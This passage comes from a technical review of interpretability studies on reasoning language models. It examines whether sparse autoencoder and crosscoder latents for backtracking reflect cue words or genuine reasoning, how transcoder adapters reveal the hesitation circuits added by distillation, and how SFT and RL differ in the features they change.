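The cue, such as the word "wait", always points in the direction **v**₁ with strength a. The variable part has overall strength b, spread at random over k − 1 other directions. We generously assume a perfect dictionary with one latent for each direction.

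An L1 penalty with weight λ reduces the size of every activation by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. Suppose the cue's strength a and the variable part's total strength b are both 1, and λ is 0.4. The cue keeps an activation of 0.8. If the variable part is spread over 100 directions, its typical strength in each is 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2, and on average only about 1% of its squared length survives. If it is spread over four directions, about half survives. TopK has a similar bias because it keeps only a few activations, too few to represent a hundred small contributions.

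The theorem assumes that the variable part has no preferred direction. If all backtracking, however worded, shifted the activations partly in one shared direction, that direction would be as stable as a recurring word, and an SAE could represent it just as efficiently. The theorem therefore explains how an SAE could miss a spread-out process, but experiments would have to show whether reasoning is spread out in this way. Ma and colleagues describe the theory's value as motivational.

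### Replies in defence of reasoning latents

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to individual latents that are supposed to represent one thing. Reasoning could still be spread across many latents, or a latent could respond to both a word and the process behind it. They also chose latents by Cohen's d rather than ReasonScore, so they did not specifically test the 46 latents that Galichin and colleagues selected.

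Some steering effects are hard to attribute to a single word. Steering latent 61104 shortened the model's thinking by 3% to 8% on the three benchmarks where it raised accuracy. If the latent only made the model write more hesitation words, we would expect longer answers. The accuracy gains are small enough to need replication.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*. They looked for latents whose activation differed between a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and one that asks for a direct answer, and kept those that consistently had a positive effect when steered on training problems. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked for direct answers, steering these latents at only the first generated token raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 24.5%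 to 73.3%. This is close to the 79.3% it reached when asked to reason. They also report that the latents are not tied to particular wording, and that suppressing them lowers accuracy even when the prompt asks for reasoning.

However, the steered model wrote 83 tokens on average instead of 17. Steering may have changed how the answer began, and the model then worked through the problem as it would after any similar opening. Ma and colleagues argue more generally that steering a latent can make a cue word more likely, and that the model's existing tendencies then produce the change in behaviour. Giving the unsteered model the same opening would help show whether the opening alone produces the effect.

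Their own steering experiment provides little evidence either way. Steering with the strongest of three latents in Gemma-3-12B reduced accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing among the four options would be expected to score 25%, so the intervention probably disrupted the output as a whole.

Another reply is that SAEs encode too little text at once. Wang and colleagues averaged the activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens before encoding them. On Qwen3.5-9B-Base, their SAE detected 66% of backtracking passages after the cue words were gone, compared with under 5% for SAEs that encode one token at a time. Similarly, in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026), latents for whole reasoning steps helped to predict whether a step was correct, while token-level latents mostly did no better than simple statistical baselines.

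These results suggest that the activations contain information about the process that token-level latents miss. The model in Wang and colleagues' experiment is also a base model, so a base model may represent backtracking even if a token-level crosscoder finds no backtracking latent on the base side.

### Complete answers can pass for good reasoning

Rewards seem to offer a way to avoid relying on vocabulary, because they can sort solutions by quality instead of style. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts from GRPO training.

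They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when each forms a tight cluster far from the other. With all latents, the score was 0.005. They then kept only the latents that each separated the groups on their own and projected them into a low-dimensional map, which raised the score to 0.79. Much of this increase comes from choosing latents because they separate the groups, then measuring the separation on the same data.

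Whether the answer is complete largely explains what remains. Among high-reward attempts, 99% had a boxed final answer and 100% closed their reasoning block, compared with 69% and 83% of low-reward attempts. A classifier given only length, a closed block and a boxed answer reached an AUC of 0.70, meaning that it ranks a random high-reward attempt above a random low-reward one 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier based on words and phrases reached an AUC of 0.75 on held-out attempts. An SAE trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups, with a silhouette score of 0.02 even after similar selection.

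The experiment is small and each result comes from a single run, but the confound applies directly to RL. Training that rewards correct final answers also favours attempts that finish and give the answer in a recognisable form. A latent that represents a solution being complete could therefore be mistaken for a reasoning feature that RL had strengthened.

*Thinking vs. NoThinking* trained one SAE on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers with written reasoning and another on its answers without it, then suppressed the three latents with the highest total activation on easy problems. Boxed answers almost disappeared and mathematical notation became much rarer. The study takes this as evidence that reasoning and formatting share features. But latents with high total activation may be important for almost any output, and the study didn't suppress random latents for comparison. It also measured word counts,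 format and length rather than accuracy, so it can't separate damage to reasoning from damage to writing.

### What this does to a comparison of checkpoints

Distillation trains a model to write hesitation words that its base model rarely uses. If a researcher records each model's activations on its own answers, a feature that detects these words will be far more active in the distilled model, even if the feature is identical in both. The researcher can then mistake it for a feature that training added.

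Crosscoders avoid this version of the problem because both models process the same text. But in the distilled model's training data, "wait" signals that a revision is about to follow. The distilled model may therefore represent the word more strongly than the base model does, or have a latent that promotes writing it, without any new representation of self-correction. Baek and Tegmark dismissed the base model's "wait" latents as word detectors, and the same objection applies to the distilled model's.

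Ma and colleagues' results show that latents can pass the usual selection test in a model that was never trained on R1's traces, so passing it is little evidence of what training changed. In base Llama-3.1-8B, the selected latents separated reasoning from other text at least as well as those in the distilled version, with average d values of 0.85 and 1.02 on the two sets of traces, compared with 0.68 and 0.78. The layers and SAEs differ, so the base model is not necessarily better at this.

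Galichin and colleagues have the best evidence that these features track more than words. They applied stage-wise diffing to base Llama and its distilled version, and counted how many of their 46 latents had a match at each stage with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. None did at the start. After the autoencoder was fine-tuned on the base model's activations on reasoning traces, 4% did. After it was fine-tuned for both the traces and the distilled model, 60% or 51% did, depending on which was introduced first. If the latents only detected words, many more of them should have appeared when the base model read the same traces.

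But the final stages had two rounds of fine-tuning instead of one, and they ended with the same model and kind of text that the 46 latents came from. We should therefore expect more matches there. Distillation could also have rotated the direction that represents a word. An SAE trained from scratch on the base model's activations for R1's traces would give a fairer comparison.

The choice of vocabulary also affects comparisons between distillation and RL. ORZ-32B hardly ever writes "wait", so a search based on words typical of R1 could find fewer reasoning latents in ORZ-32B even if it checks its work just as often using different words.

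Several controls can separate a reasoning feature from a detector of words or format:

| Control | Expected from a word or format detector | Expected from a reasoning feature |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue words but keep the reasoning | Stops firing | Keeps firing |
| Put the cue words in text without reasoning | Fires | Stays silent |
| Compare good and bad solutions of equal length, all with a final answer | The difference disappears | The difference remains |
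| Block the cue words from the output while steering | The change in behaviour disappears | The behaviour still changes |
| Write the cue word into the output without steering | Same effect as steering | Smaller effect than steering |

To learn what training changed, researchers need to run the text controls on each checkpoint separately. They could run passages in which someone corrects a mistake without any cue words through the base, distilled and RL-trained models, and measure each model's activations along its own decoder direction for the latent. If only the distilled model responds, distillation probably changed what that direction represents. If all three respond, the base model already had the feature, and any difference is in how strongly each model represents the feature or how the model uses it. If none responds, the latent probably detects only the cue words.

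## Does distillation build new features or reuse those of the base model?

Ward and colleagues made R1-Distill-Llama-8B backtrack using a direction from base Llama-3.1-8B. This is the most direct evidence that distillation reuses features of the base model, although the direction does not make the base model itself backtrack.

### A direction that only the distilled model acts on

Ward and colleagues had R1-Distill-Llama-8B answer 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which the model backtracked. They ran these traces through the base model and averaged its residual stream a few tokens before each backtracking sentence. Subtracting the average over all the traces gives a steering vector:

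**v** = mean(**h** before backtracking) − mean(**h** over all traces)

The base model wrote none of this text, so the vector reflects how it processes a passage leading up to a correction. Steering worked best around layer 10 of 32, with activations from 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking began, usually at the start of the previous sentence.

They derived a second vector in the same way from the distilled model's activations. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, whereas random directions in a space with this many dimensions would have one near zero. Either vector made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but neither had this effect on the base model. A poorly estimated direction is unlikely to explain the base model's lack of response, since the vector derived from the distilled model didn't produce one either.

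Five other interventions on the distilled model, including vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem, had weaker effects. One of the five was random noise, which still made "Wait" more frequent while the text stayed coherent. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) similarly report that another model trained on R1's traces backtracked a great deal when they steered it at more than 50 times the normal activation size. Models trained on such traces may have learned to write "Wait" whenever their activations are unusual. That could explain part of the steering effect, but not why the vector had a stronger effect than noise.

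A steering vector could also work trivially, by directly making the word "wait" more likely. A transformer's last step multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix to give each possible next token a score. Ward and colleagues multiplied their vectors by this matrix and averaged the scores for all tokens containing "wait" or "but". The base model's layer-10 vector did not noticeably raise these scores. Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at causing backtracking. The layer-10 vector must therefore act through the layers between it and the output. It could still represent something like "a correction is due", which the distilled model's later layers turn into "Wait" and the base model's do not.

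It is unclear what the direction normally represents. It is active on many tokens, and the distilled model sometimes backtracks when it is inactive or fails to backtrack when it is active. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. Their measure of backtracking counts only "wait" and "hmm", so a base model that started to correct itself with "No, that is wrong" would have counted as unaffected. They studied only one distilled model and present the result as an existence proof.

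### New representations and new computations

Training can produce new representations and new computations. A new representation is a direction that carries information the base model's activations do not carry in that form. A new computation is a new rule for how the model uses a direction, whether or not the direction is new.

Suppose a direction **r** has a strength of 3 in both models before a doubtful step, and adding another direction, **d**, raises the score of "Wait". A neuron that reads **r** with a weight of 1 and a bias of −1, and writes along **d**, has an activation of ReLU(3 − 1) = 2, so it adds 2**d** to the residual stream. If distillation created this neuron, it added only a link between two directions that the base model already had. Ward and colleagues call the backtracking direction repurposed in this sense.

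The layer a researcher examines affects how such a change is labeled. A crosscoder placed before the neuron would classify **r** as shared. One placed after the neuron might learn a tuned-only latent for **d**, because **d** is active in the distilled model where it is inactive in the base model. Both results would correctly describe the same change. Detecting the link between **r** and **d** requires a method that models what a layer does with its input.

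### How a transcoder adapter works

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. The transcoder adapters of Hu and colleagues learn how distillation changed the MLPs. They keep each of the base model's MLPs frozen and place a sparse module T beside it:

T(**x**) = **c** + Σᵢ aᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ, with aᵢ(**x**) = ReLU(**w**ᵢ · **x** + bᵢ)

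The adapter T has the same form as an SAE, but it is trained to supply what the base MLP lacks rather than to reproduce its input. The goal is MLPᵇ(**x**) + T(**x**) ≈ MLPᵗ(**x**), where b stands for the base model and t for the distilled one. Each feature has an input direction **w**ᵢ and an output direction **d**ᵢ, so it describes a link like the one in the example.

The researchers build a replacement model from the distilled model's attention and embeddings, the base model's MLPs and the adapters. At layer l it computes

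**ĥ**′ₗ = **ĥ**ₗ₋₁ + Attnᵗ(**ĥ**ₗ₋₁)

**ĥ**ₗ = **ĥ**′ₗ + MLPᵇ(**ĥ**′ₗ) + T(**ĥ**′ₗ)

Perfect adapters would turn this into the distilled model. Without any adapters it is a hybrid, the distilled model with the base model's MLPs.

Training changes only the adapters and combines four kinds of loss. The output loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the replacement model's next-token probabilities are from the distilled model's. The hidden-state loss compares the two residual streams at every layer:

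L(hidden) = Σₗ ‖**ĥ**ₗ − **h**ₗ‖² / ‖**h**ₗ‖²

The bridging loss switches from one model to the other partway through. Let Fᵗ stand for the distilled model's layers after layer k, and Fʳ for the replacement model's. If **y** is the distilled model's normal output, then

L(bridge) = KL(**y**, Fᵗ(**ĥ**ₖ)) + KL(**y**, Fʳ(**h**ₖ))

This discourages later adapters from just cancelling the errors of earlier ones, because each half has to work with the other model's half. Each training step uses one randomly chosen k to save computing time. When Hu and colleagues left this loss out, the hidden states still matched well, but networks combining layers from the two models made much worse predictions.

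The fourth loss is an L1 sparsity penalty, Σ aᵢ‖**d**ᵢ‖, summed over features and layers. As in a crosscoder, this penalty can suppress weak changes. But an adapter doesn't need to learn a computation that both models share, because the base MLP already supplies it. This avoids a problem with crosscoders, which can split one shared concept into a base-only latent and a tuned-only latent.

But an adapter feature isn't necessarily a new computation. If distillation multiplied an existing neuron's output by 1.5, the difference between the MLPs would be half of that neuron's original output, and an adapter could learn a feature that copies the neuron. Comparing each feature's input and output directions with those of the base model's neurons would show how many features are copies of amplified neurons.

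### How closely the adapters match the distilled model

Hu and colleagues used 50,000 reasoning traces by QwQ-32B to train adapters on the difference between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with 8,192 features at each of 28 layers. They trained five versions with different sparsity. On 5 million tokens written by the distilled model, they measured how often each model's most likely next token differed from the distilled model's.

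| Model | Different top token |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid, no adapters | 28.5% |
| Sparsest adapter (0.1 active features per layer and token) | 13.6% |
| Densest adapter (10 active features) | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with its MLPs fine-tuned directly | 8.5% |

The last row is roughly the best that any change to the MLPs can do with this training text, so the densest adapter loses little performance by being sparse. Ordinary transcoders, which have to reproduce a whole MLP, typically need 20 to 200 active features. The change that distillation made to the MLPs is therefore much simpler to describe than the MLPs themselves.

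The adapters also produced answers as long as the distilled model's, from about 4,000 tokens on MATH-500 to 13,000 on AIME 2025. They typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that distillation had added. The hybrid averaged 29.4% across four benchmarks. Its answers were about 1,200 tokens long and showed little sign of reasoning.

The hybrid's failure shows that the new attention weights cannot produce this reasoning with the old MLPs. The attention changes may still be important, since every adapter result also depends on them. Nearly a third of the hybrid's answers broke down into repetition, compared with 0.2% of the distilled model's, so part of the hybrid's poor performance may come from combining parts that were not trained together.

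### What the new features respond to

GPT-5-mini classified 7,000 features from one adapter based on the text that activated them and the tokens they promoted. It labelled 48% as general language features, 37% as related to mathematics, science or code, and only 8.6% as related to behaviour typical of reasoning models, such as hesitation or checking. Hu and colleagues suggest that more of distillation's effect may come from domain knowledge than from mechanisms specific to reasoning.

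The count only weakly supports that suggestion. It weights every feature equally, regardless of how much the feature affects the output. All the text came from reasoning traces on mathematics, code and science, so features were likely to fire on technical passages. The instructions to GPT-5-mini classed phrases such as "let x be" as technical and "therefore" as general language, which leaves a fairly narrow definition of reasoning. The same method classed about 3% of ordinary MLP neurons as reasoning-related in both the base and the distilled model.

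These classes also don't show whether a feature responds to a representation already in the base model or to a new one. Hu and colleagues tested this separately. For each feature, they noted where it fired in the replacement model, then projected the base and distilled models' hidden states onto its input direction. For each model, they took the places with the strongest responses, as many as the feature had originally fired in. The places found with the distilled model's hidden states matched the original ones much better than those found with the base model's.

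Many adapter features therefore read something that the base model does not represent in quite the same way. But the hidden states at a late layer already contain the effects of every earlier change. One new computation at layer 5 could alter what hundreds of features read at layer 20, even if all of them ultimately depend on old representations. Breaking the result down by layer would help, because such effects have less opportunity to build up in the early layers.

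### Why the model writes "Wait"

Hu and colleagues examined hesitation most closely, starting with one problem from AIME 2025. It asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, these numerals equal b + 7 and 9b + 7, so b + 7 has to divide 56, and the bases are 21 and 49. After about 1,100 tokens, the replacement model correctly concluded that the sum is 70, but its most likely next token was "Wait".

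They traced this prediction with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an output. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the adapter features and the possible next tokens. The connections between nodes include the effects of the base model's MLPs, which have no nodes of their own.

The largest contributions came from "hesitation output features", whose output directions promote words such as "Wait". Few other adapter features fed into these. Some of their input came from "template features", which fire only on formatting tokens in the prompt, such as the markers for the user's and model's turns. The rest came from the text's tokens through the base model's own computations. Earlier hesitation words also contributed directly to the prediction, which fits the tendency of base models to continue patterns.

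The proposed answer, 70, made no meaningful contribution, and neither did any adapter feature for checking a result or expressing uncertainty. The graphs looked similar when the model wrote "Wait" in the middle of its reasoning and when a typo in the prompt seemed to confuse it. In these examples, the model seems to hesitate more because it learned to do so at certain places in a text than because a check failed.

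The graph cannot rule out a role for doubt, because it would have no node for a doubt signal that the base model already computes. Evidence of such a signal exists in larger models. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32B models, including R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Whenever a model proposed an answer, they prompted it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ratings.

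Adding the resulting direction to the distilled model lowered the probability of a word such as "Wait" after a proposed answer by 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 40 points. A direction derived from backtracking had about as large an effect on the next word but barely changed the confidence rating, so the confidence direction does more than change the probability of "Wait".

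Confidence can therefore influence hesitation, but it may not be the usual cause. Across the three models, the correlation between stated confidence and settling on an answer was only 0.15, or 0.22 within a single trace. These figures are low but not negligible, because the uneven split between final and earlier proposals caps the possible correlation at a little under 0.6. Cheng and colleagues did not look for the direction in the base models, so their results don't show whether distillation created the signal or only connected it to backtracking.

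### Removing and adding the hesitation features

To test the explanation suggested by the graph, Hu and colleagues searched all 229,000 features for the two types. They found 4,812 that strongly promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and 811 that fire mainly at one fixed position in the prompt format. These 5,623 features are 2.4% of the total. They removed these features from the full adapter and, in a second experiment, added them to the hybrid.

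| Replacement model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Without hesitation output features | 1.5 |
| Without either type | 0.5 |
| Hybrid | Near 0 |
| Hybrid with template features | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with hesitation output features | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both types | 8.2 |

The removal result is partly circular, since most of these features were chosen because they promote the words that then disappeared. Adding the features is more informative. Adding both types together has almost five times the sum of their separate effects, so the template features seem to prepare the model for hesitation that the output features then produce. The template features may mark the text as a conversation in which the model should reason at length.

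Removing both types cut the average answer from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy stayed the same on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and the AMC 2023 mathematics competition, but fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025, the hardest of the four. Suppressing the features in the distilled model itself also shortened its answers, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy. Much of the visible hesitation is therefore unnecessary on easier problems, but some of it may help on hard ones.

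Hu and colleagues call the features necessary and sufficient for hesitation. The claim of sufficiency depends on the hybrid, which already has the distilled model's attention weights. An MLP cannot pass information between positions, so a template feature in the prompt can affect a word a thousand tokens later only through attention. Adding the same features to the base model would show whether the circuit also needs the new attention weights. The claim of sufficiency is also limited to producing hesitation words; it does not extend to solving more problems.

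As a control, the researchers removed or added up to 50,000 random features, and this had smaller effects. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) shows why the choice of control matters. Kim, Jung and colleagues distilled reasoning from three families of teachers into models of at most about 1 billion parameters. They found a group of directions in the weight changes whose removal left 3% to 4% of the students' hesitation markers. Removing random directions of equal total size from the same weight changes left 4% with one family of teachers, and 24% and 29% with the other two.

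So for some students, almost any large cut to what training had added would have stopped the hesitation. Hu and colleagues' control used nine times as many features as the real intervention, which makes this explanation less likely for their result. But many random features may rarely fire, so a control matched by total contribution would be more convincing. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding directions back was harder than removing them. At double strength the directions restored early hesitation, but most students got stuck in loops and rarely finished an answer.

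### The changes in attention

Transcoder adapters use the distilled model's attention weights unchanged, so other methods are needed to measure what those weights contribute. In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, Shao and Wu (2025) moved parts of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B into its base model. Moving only the attention output projection, the matrix through which attention writes to the residual stream, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 6.7% to 20.0%, compared with 23.3% for the complete distilled model. When they moved only the MLPs, the resulting model produced nonsense.

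These figures correspond to two, six and seven correct answers out of 30. At 7B, the size of Hu and colleagues' models, moving the output projection made answers longer but did not notably improve accuracy. This is consistent with the hybrid's failure at that size and suggests that the new attention weights and the new MLPs depend on each other.

Experiments that restrict which weights are trained suggest a different answer. Shao and Wu trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces, updating only the output projections, normalization, embeddings and output layer. The model reached 36.7% on AIME 2024, matching the score from training all the weights, but it improved much less on GPQA Diamond.

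Ward, Riechers and Shai trained the same model on a similar set of 1,000 traces, but with a rank-1 LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and adds to each matrix a change that reads from only one direction and writes to only one. The additions contained less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, yet recovered 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning on three benchmarks. The model still did better than before training when the researchers removed the additions to attention, but when they removed the additions to the MLPs, it did worse than before training on one benchmark and poorly on the others.

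The location of the change therefore seems to depend on which weights training can alter. Attention can account for much of the improvement when it is the only large component trained, but the MLPs account for more when both are trained. Hesitation features were found in the MLPs of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but this does not mean that distillation has to put them there.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, report that distillation adds attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, to a model's circuit. They built each model's circuit from the connections that mattered most when they contrasted the opening of a reasoning model's answer with the opening of an ordinary model's answer. The distilled model's circuit kept about two thirds of the attention heads and all of the MLPs in the base model's circuit, and it also included many new heads. They describe the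 new heads as extending the existing mechanisms.

A head can enter such a circuit because it became slightly more important, so "new" means only that the head was newly selected. The contrast between openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine" may also favour heads that control style. Disabling the new heads in the 1.5B model lowered its score on AIME 2025 from 26.6% to 16.6%, but the same kind of intervention in the 7B model raised its score on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 53.3%. Park and colleagues therefore show that distillation changes how the model uses attention, but provide little evidence that the added heads do the reasoning.

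### Weighing new against reused

A 2025 workshop study, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, makes the broadest claim for reuse. It used crosscoders to examine supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought and concludes that this training repurposes shared features for reasoning and suppresses base-only ones. Steering base models with the features it identified improved their performance by 3.46%. The model learned no reasoning when training could not change the shared features, but it still learned to reason when training could not change the base-only features, so their suppression appears to be an unnecessary side effect.

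The blocking experiment is not decisive. Shared features make up the great majority of most crosscoders, so blocking them may leave little for training to change. Blocking an equally large random set of features would be a fairer comparison. The number of base-only features also depends heavily on the sparsity rule, as Minder and colleagues found in Gemma.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested reuse by applying SAEs trained on base models to their chat versions. The share of variance that the SAEs failed to explain rose by about 5 percentage points when the text changed from ordinary to chat, and by only another 2 to 3 when the model changed from base to chat. On tokens where the two models' activations differed substantially, the models mostly activated different latents. Chat training therefore seems to change when old features fire more than it adds new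 ones. But a rare new feature would barely affect the explained variance, and these models were not trained to reason.

*From Outcome to Representation* (2026) reports that neurons important for reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct also improve reasoning when amplified in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Both models come from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so the neurons probably acquired this role before distillation. The experiment doesn't show how much of the model's improvement from distillation depends on them.

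The main evidence for new representations is tuned-only crosscoder latents, and these are unreliable. Minder and colleagues also compared a 1.5B Qwen model with a Nemotron version trained for reasoning. Their L1 crosscoder found 59 tuned-only latents, but latent scaling showed that 58 of them were artifacts, the highest rate for any pair of models they tested. The "wait" latents reported by Baek and Tegmark and by Troitskii and colleagues come from the same type of crosscoder.

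The evidence for new computations is stronger. The adapters reproduce most of the distilled model's behaviour by adding links to frozen base MLPs, and a small set of those links produces hesitation in a model that otherwise hardly hesitates. Some links may be amplified versions of old ones, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost never writes "wait", so amplification alone probably doesn't explain the hesitation circuit. Reuse is also easier to reconcile with Venhoff and colleagues' view that distillation installs new mechanisms, since a mechanism can be new even if everything it reads was already in the base model.

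Ward and colleagues found the old direction in Llama, and Hu and colleagues found the new links in Qwen, but no one has yet shown both in one model. An adapter trained on Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version could test whether they are connected. If its hesitation output features respond when researchers add the backtracking direction at layer 10, and removing those features stops the direction from causing backtracking, then distillation built a new circuit on an old representation. If removing them makes no difference, the direction must act by another route, possibly through the attention weights that the adapters leave out.

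## How do distillation and RL differ when both start from the same base model and problems?

Shi and colleagues compared distillation and RL by training two copies of each base model, one with SFT and one with RL, on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, and repeated part of the analysis with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The SFT and RL models trained on the same problems, with one pass over the data. The SFT models also had solutions to imitate, which came from Qwen3-32B, a larger and much stronger reasoning model, and were kept only if the final answer was correct. The RL models were trained with GRPO, using eight attempts per problem, a reward for matching the reference answer and no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

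### Scores inside and outside mathematics

| Benchmark (% correct) | Qwen3-4B base | SFT | RL | Qwen2.5-7B base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 23.6 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
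| HeadQA (medicine) | 31.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |
| SciQ (science) | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

RL scored higher than SFT on every benchmark. Outside mathematics, RL raised nine of the ten scores, while SFT lowered nine. Shi and colleagues aimed to explain this contrast, which they describe as RL generalizing and SFT forgetting.

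Most of the differences outside mathematics are only a few points, and the large ones come from CommonsenseQA and SciQ. After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 77.6% to 30.1% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing among the five options gives 20%. One pass over mathematics solutions is unlikely to erase that much everyday knowledge. The evaluation software normally scores these benchmarks by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the answer options before it generates any reasoning. A model trained to start with long reasoning could do badly on such a test even if it retained the knowledge. Similarly, some of the 30 points that Qwen3-4B gained from RL on CommonsenseQA may have come from becoming more likely to pick an option.

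The mathematics scores also depend on the test setup. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.8% on MATH-500 for Qwen3-4B-Base, whereas Shi and colleagues measured 26.0%. One pass of similar SFT raised the 70.8% score only to 77.1%. Much of Shi and colleagues' 42-point gain may therefore come from the model learning to finish an answer and present it in the expected form.

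The AIME scores are weak evidence. Shi and colleagues describe them as averages over ten runs, but all twelve match a whole number of problems solved out of 30, as scores from single runs would. If they are from single runs, RL's largest lead over SFT is four problems.

### More one-sided latents after SFT

Shi and colleagues paired each base model with each of its tuned versions and trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of each pair. In every pair, most latents had an NRN near 0.5. With SFT, a substantial number of latents were above 0.8, some of them close to 1, and a noticeable group was close to 0. Few latents were near 0 or 1 with RL. Llama showed the same contrast.

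The joint crosscoders for the base, SFT and RL versions of each Qwen model gave a similar result. Many latents had a high Model Attribution Score for the SFT model, but far fewer did for the RL model. The researchers conclude that SFT adds many specialised features and discards old ones, while RL mainly preserves and reweights shared features.

They report only the distribution of each model's scores, so it remains unknown how many new features SFT and RL have in common.

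These crosscoders use an L1 penalty, and Shi and colleagues do not report latent scaling, the check that exposed most one-sided latents in Gemma as artifacts. The penalty affects both kinds of training, but it can exaggerate the contrast between them. Suppose it shortens every decoder vector by 0.2, and a concept has a strength of 0.25 in the base model:

| | Strength after training | Decoder lengths (base, tuned) | NRN | NRN without shortening |
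|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 0.3 | 0.05, 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| SFT | 1 | 0.05, 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The base model has this concept, but the SFT latent would look almost unique to the tuned model. The long right-hand tail could therefore be mostly base-model features that SFT made much stronger.

Half of the crosscoders' training text was R1's traces, so the text probably resembles the SFT model's writing more than the RL model's. This may also have favoured SFT.

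### Does the learning rate explain the difference?

The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for RL. With Adam, the usual optimizer for such training, the size of each update depends mainly on the learning rate, so an SFT step could move the weights about fifty times as far as an RL step. Both values are typical for their method, so the experiment fairly compares common recipes. But we can't tell from it whether SFT changed more features because it trains the model to imitate or because it moved the weights further.

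Studies of forgetting differ on how much the learning rate matters. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which compared SFT with RL on several tasks, found that a smaller learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT, but that the model then fell short on the target task, even with more passes over the data. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, revisited the case in which that study found the most forgetting, Llama-3.1-8B trained on a general-knowledge test. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO's score on the new task and lost essentially none of the model's earlier abilities. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained to call tools, a similar change lowered the score on the new task by one percentage point and preserved nine points on the old ones.

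These results may not carry over to long reasoning traces. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass over such traces, a lower learning rate did more damage. The score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 64.2% in the base model to 54.3% at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 40.5% at 1 × 10⁻⁵. They suggest that performance dips and then recovers as training continues, so slower training leaves the model in the dip for longer. Repeating Shi and colleagues' experiment with equal learning rates would therefore not be enough. Comparing SFT and RL checkpoints with the same gain in mathematics, at several levels of gain, would be more informative.

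*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) comes close to such a comparison by studying how SFT and RL change the base model's circuits, here meaning the attention heads that a task depends on. It reports that SFT and RL disturb these circuits about equally when the gain on the new task is small, but that SFT reorganizes them much more when the gain is large. The RL model preserved them better even though its output probabilities had moved further from the base model's. The amount of change in a model's outputs is thus a poor guide to the amount of change inside, and small steps may not fully explain why RL preserves the circuits better.

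Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also give a theoretical reason to expect a difference in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They model an answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. Suppose the base model uses method A on 50% of attempts at a type of problem, method B on 30% and method C on 20%. Only A and C work, and the teacher always uses C. With a very weak penalty for drifting from the base model, RL removes B and keeps the ratio of A to C, so A rises to 71% and C to 29%. With no such penalty, as in Shi and colleagues' training, RL settles on A, the working method that the base model used most. SFT settles on C because it reinforces only what the teacher demonstrated.

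In this example, RL stays closer to the base model at any learning rate. But the example assumes a fixed set of strategies, so we can't use it to learn whether real RL training creates new ones. The difference in the example also depends on the teacher, because SFT and RL without a drift penalty would have ended in the same place if the teacher had used method A.

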